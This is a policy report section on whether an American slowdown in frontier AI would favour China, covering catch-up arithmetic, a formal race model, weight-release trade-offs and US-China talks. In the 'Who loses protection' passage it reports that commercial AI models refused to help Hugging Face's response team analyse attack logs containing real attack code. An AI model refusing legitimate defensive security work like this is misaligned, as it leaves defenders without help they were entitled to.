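Dario Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) reports that Democrats will have a chance to pass AI rules when they take over Congress in January, but that Trump prefers industry "self-policing".

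### Would the rival catch up?

Restraint by leading powers would not favour most of the states and groups in this report. North Korea, for example, cannot train a frontier model because it lacks chips, and it would still lack them if Anthropic slowed down. The argument against slowing down alone is mainly about China.

Whether an American slowdown would favour China depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American ones. Suppose a follower is six months behind, which is Epoch AI's stricter average for open models, and the leader halves its speed. If the follower does all its own research, it gains half a month on the leader every month and catches up in a year. If half of its progress comes from copying the leader, it slows to three-quarters of its old speed and takes two years to catch up. In that time the leader would have gained a year for safety work, about what Amodei hopes for,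 without being overtaken.

Nobody knows how much of followers' progress comes from leaders, but there are good reasons to think the share is well above zero. Followers copy ideas that have worked for leaders, hire their former staff and distil their models. Some copying goes the other way, since DeepSeek publishes its methods and American developers can use them.

Copying can help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. A Chinese company that reached the American frontier would have no better model to distil and would have to pay for the failed experiments itself. It would still be short of chips, unless Washington relaxed its controls. The Trump administration has been relaxing them while refusing to slow AI development, and the nearly 900,000 chips it had approved for China by May 2026 could also shrink the American lead.

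### What a lead is worth

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it. He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. Factories, energy, engineers and alliances also determine what a country can do with a model. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

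A small lead can be decisive where one side's gain is the other's loss. Heim and Pilz give chess as an example and think trading may be another. The same is probably true of some military uses, since an army that finds a flaw in its enemy's network first may need only a few days' advantage. A six-month lead in models that draft documents would matter much less.

Jackson describes five races: to develop the most advanced AI, to use it in the economy, to supply it to the world, to use it for military power, and to avoid large-scale disasters. In his hypothetical scenarios, a country that adopts AI later but has fewer accidents could pull ahead over time, because accidents and misuse reduce the gains. The scenarios show that the first country to build a model may not gain the most from it.

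### A model of a race

Even if a lead is valuable, racing for it can make AI less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams that trade safety for speed.

- Several teams (n of them) race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins.
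- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e is enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A large μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The price is an extra risk of ε whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the price:

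> s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
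| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In a model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. Cheaper training is a worry because it adds teams. The researchers were more surprised that knowledge adds to the danger. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing has to choose its precautions for an average case. Governments that share information about their models' capabilities could therefore make each other more nervous.

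All the teams in the model follow the same rule, so Armstrong and colleagues do not say what happens when one of them holds back alone. Their assumptions are enough to calculate it for two teams with μ and e both at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. If both race, each sets its safety at 0.5 and has a 25 per cent chance of building an AI that succeeds. If one team instead publicly commits to complete safety, the other's best reply is a safety level of about 0.82, because it already has an advantage and any further cut would endanger its own victory. The less careful team then wins two races out of three, and its chance of success rises to 54 per cent. But the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 12 per cent, and the careful team's own chance of success rises to 33 per cent.

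In this version of the race, restraint helps the rival, as critics say, but it also leaves the careful team better off. This holds only if the rival knows about the commitment and believes it. If the rival carried on at 0.5, the careful team would succeed only one time in eight. The result also reverses if a government would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. At an enmity of 2, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out, the careful team would do better to race. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and his opponents may be about how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with losing control of AI.

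Armstrong and colleagues point out that, unlike teams in the model, real ones would have vague information, would dislike some rivals more than others, and would adjust step by step. There may also be no finish line, a doubt that Jackson also reports. In the model, followers cannot copy the winner and safety only slows a team down, although an AI system that ignores its instructions is also a bad product. Amodei says that Anthropic's safety practices have attracted recruits and pushed other companies to adopt similar ones, which he calls a "Race to the Top". His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he admits that competition can also push the other way.

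### Who loses protection

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how restrictions can hurt defenders. The company's response team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers with commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the job on its own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Commey, who describes the case, warns that nobody has compared the two approaches under the same conditions, and that public release of the attacking model might not have prevented the break-in.

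Who may use an existing AI model is a separate question from how fast developers build the next one. Commey's mathematical model addresses the first question. In it, skilled attackers gain an advantage in access if they wait less than defenders, but withholding the AI model can still be the better choice because of the harm casual criminals would do with it if it were released. People often summarise the idea as withholding helping only if it delays attackers more than defenders, which is a broader claim than his result supports.

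A simplified version of the model can have a reversal threshold. The developer should release the weights if skilled attackers would find a substitute faster than this threshold, and withhold them otherwise. The threshold does not always exist, since casual misuse may be so harmful that withholding is always better.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose skilled attackers with the model would do $100 million of damage a year, and defenders with it would prevent $180 million. Release gives each group the model now instead of after an average wait of T years. Commey discounts the future at a rate of 0.35 a year, so that later harm counts for less. The share of the yearly amount that release adds is then:

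> 0.35 × T ÷ (1 + 0.35 × T)

The dollar figures are invented, and the waits are Commey's own illustrative values.

| Effect of release, per year | Little casual crime | A lot of casual crime |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders, who would otherwise wait 1.43 years | +$60 million | +$60 million |
| Skilled attackers, who would otherwise wait 1.05 years | −$27 million | −$27 million |
| Casual criminals | −$15 million | −$45 million |
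| Cost of being unable to withdraw the model | −$5 million | −$5 million |
| Total | +$13 million | −$17 million |
| Attackers' wait at which the answer changes | 1.9 years | 3.8 months |

Withholding delays defenders more than skilled attackers in both columns, yet it is the better policy when there is a lot of casual crime. The slogan can also fail the other way, because with little casual crime, release would still be slightly better even if withholding delayed skilled attackers by 1.8 years, longer than it delayed defenders.

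Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the model's weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, giving defenders the model first and publishing it later in 31 per cent, keeping it private in 18 per cent, and publishing it with few restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. With narrower or wider ranges, the share for keeping the model private varies between 8 and 32 per cent.

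Early access protects defenders only if they finish their repairs before attackers get a substitute. If attackers need five and a half months on average to get one, the middle of AISI's lag range for open models, Commey's formula gives defenders who need about five months on average a 53 per cent chance of finishing first during a one-year head start. Defenders who need two years on average have a 17 per cent chance. AISI's lag is only a proxy for how long a particular attacker would have to wait.

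Commey thinks that producing possible attacks often takes fewer resources than checking and installing every repair. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them, but it published no figures on how quickly the flaws are fixed. If repair is the slowest step, slower progress at the frontier helps defenders, because fewer new flaws come to light while they fix the old ones. A power that slowed down would lose protection mainly if a rival built something that the power's own models could not match. That risk is greater in biology than in computer security.

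### Talks between Washington and Beijing

If the United States and China both slowed down, neither would have to fear the other overtaking it. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI".

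Before the two leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange good practices for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also quotes investor Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. Researcher Christopher LaRoche thought the channel could help if AI agents broke into important systems in the other country, because the two governments would otherwise struggle to prove that nobody had ordered an attack.

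Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency's report that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a limit on how fast anyone develops AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

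Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An assessment that runs to the end of 2027 should therefore not count on a joint slowdown. The incident channel may still be useful, since it needs much less trust than a treaty that requires inspections.

### The leaders' privilege

Chinese state media see the American proposals as an attempt by the leaders to keep their advantage. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that *China Daily* called Amodei's plan a way to blunt China's progress and compared it with a club that writes its rules before announcing its guest list. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, another state newspaper, which accused Washington of protecting a monopoly and shutting China out of global rule-making. These criticisms are hard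 to dismiss as propaganda because Amodei wants to preserve an American lead. But *China Daily* also accepted that the two countries should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

The complaint is older than AI. India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the others promise not to get them. The treaty at least offers the others help with civil nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks, whereas American chip controls offer an embargoed state nothing in return. Poorer states that face no embargo worry that they will pay the leaders for access on whatever terms the leaders set. Commey notes that China's 2025 plan for governing AI promises these states shared open-source projects and training, and that a Chinese-backed cooperation organisation will have its headquarters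 in Shanghai.

Open weights don't remove the inequality. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. Servers with that many chips would cost about $3.6 million at the prices used earlier, more than most hospitals and universities in poor countries can afford. China's position has become harder to defend now that it has drafted its own export rules for AI.

Unfairness makes controls harder to enforce, but it does not prove that they fail, and few people think every government should have the best tools for breaking into networks. Malaysia and its neighbours have to inspect data centres and give up Chinese customers to make the American rules work, and they will be less willing to do so if the rules seem designed to keep them behind. Offering such states affordable access to good models, or help with repairing their own networks, would give them a reason to cooperate.

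### A slower frontier and North Korea

A slowdown by American developers could affect only abilities that nobody has built yet, not the hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 already have. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, they would reach those new abilities later, and North Korea would have to wait longer for weights to download. If Chinese developers depend very little on American models, they could overtake the Americans. North Korea would then have the world's best models with almost no lag, provided that Chinese companies kept publishing them, which is no longer certain.
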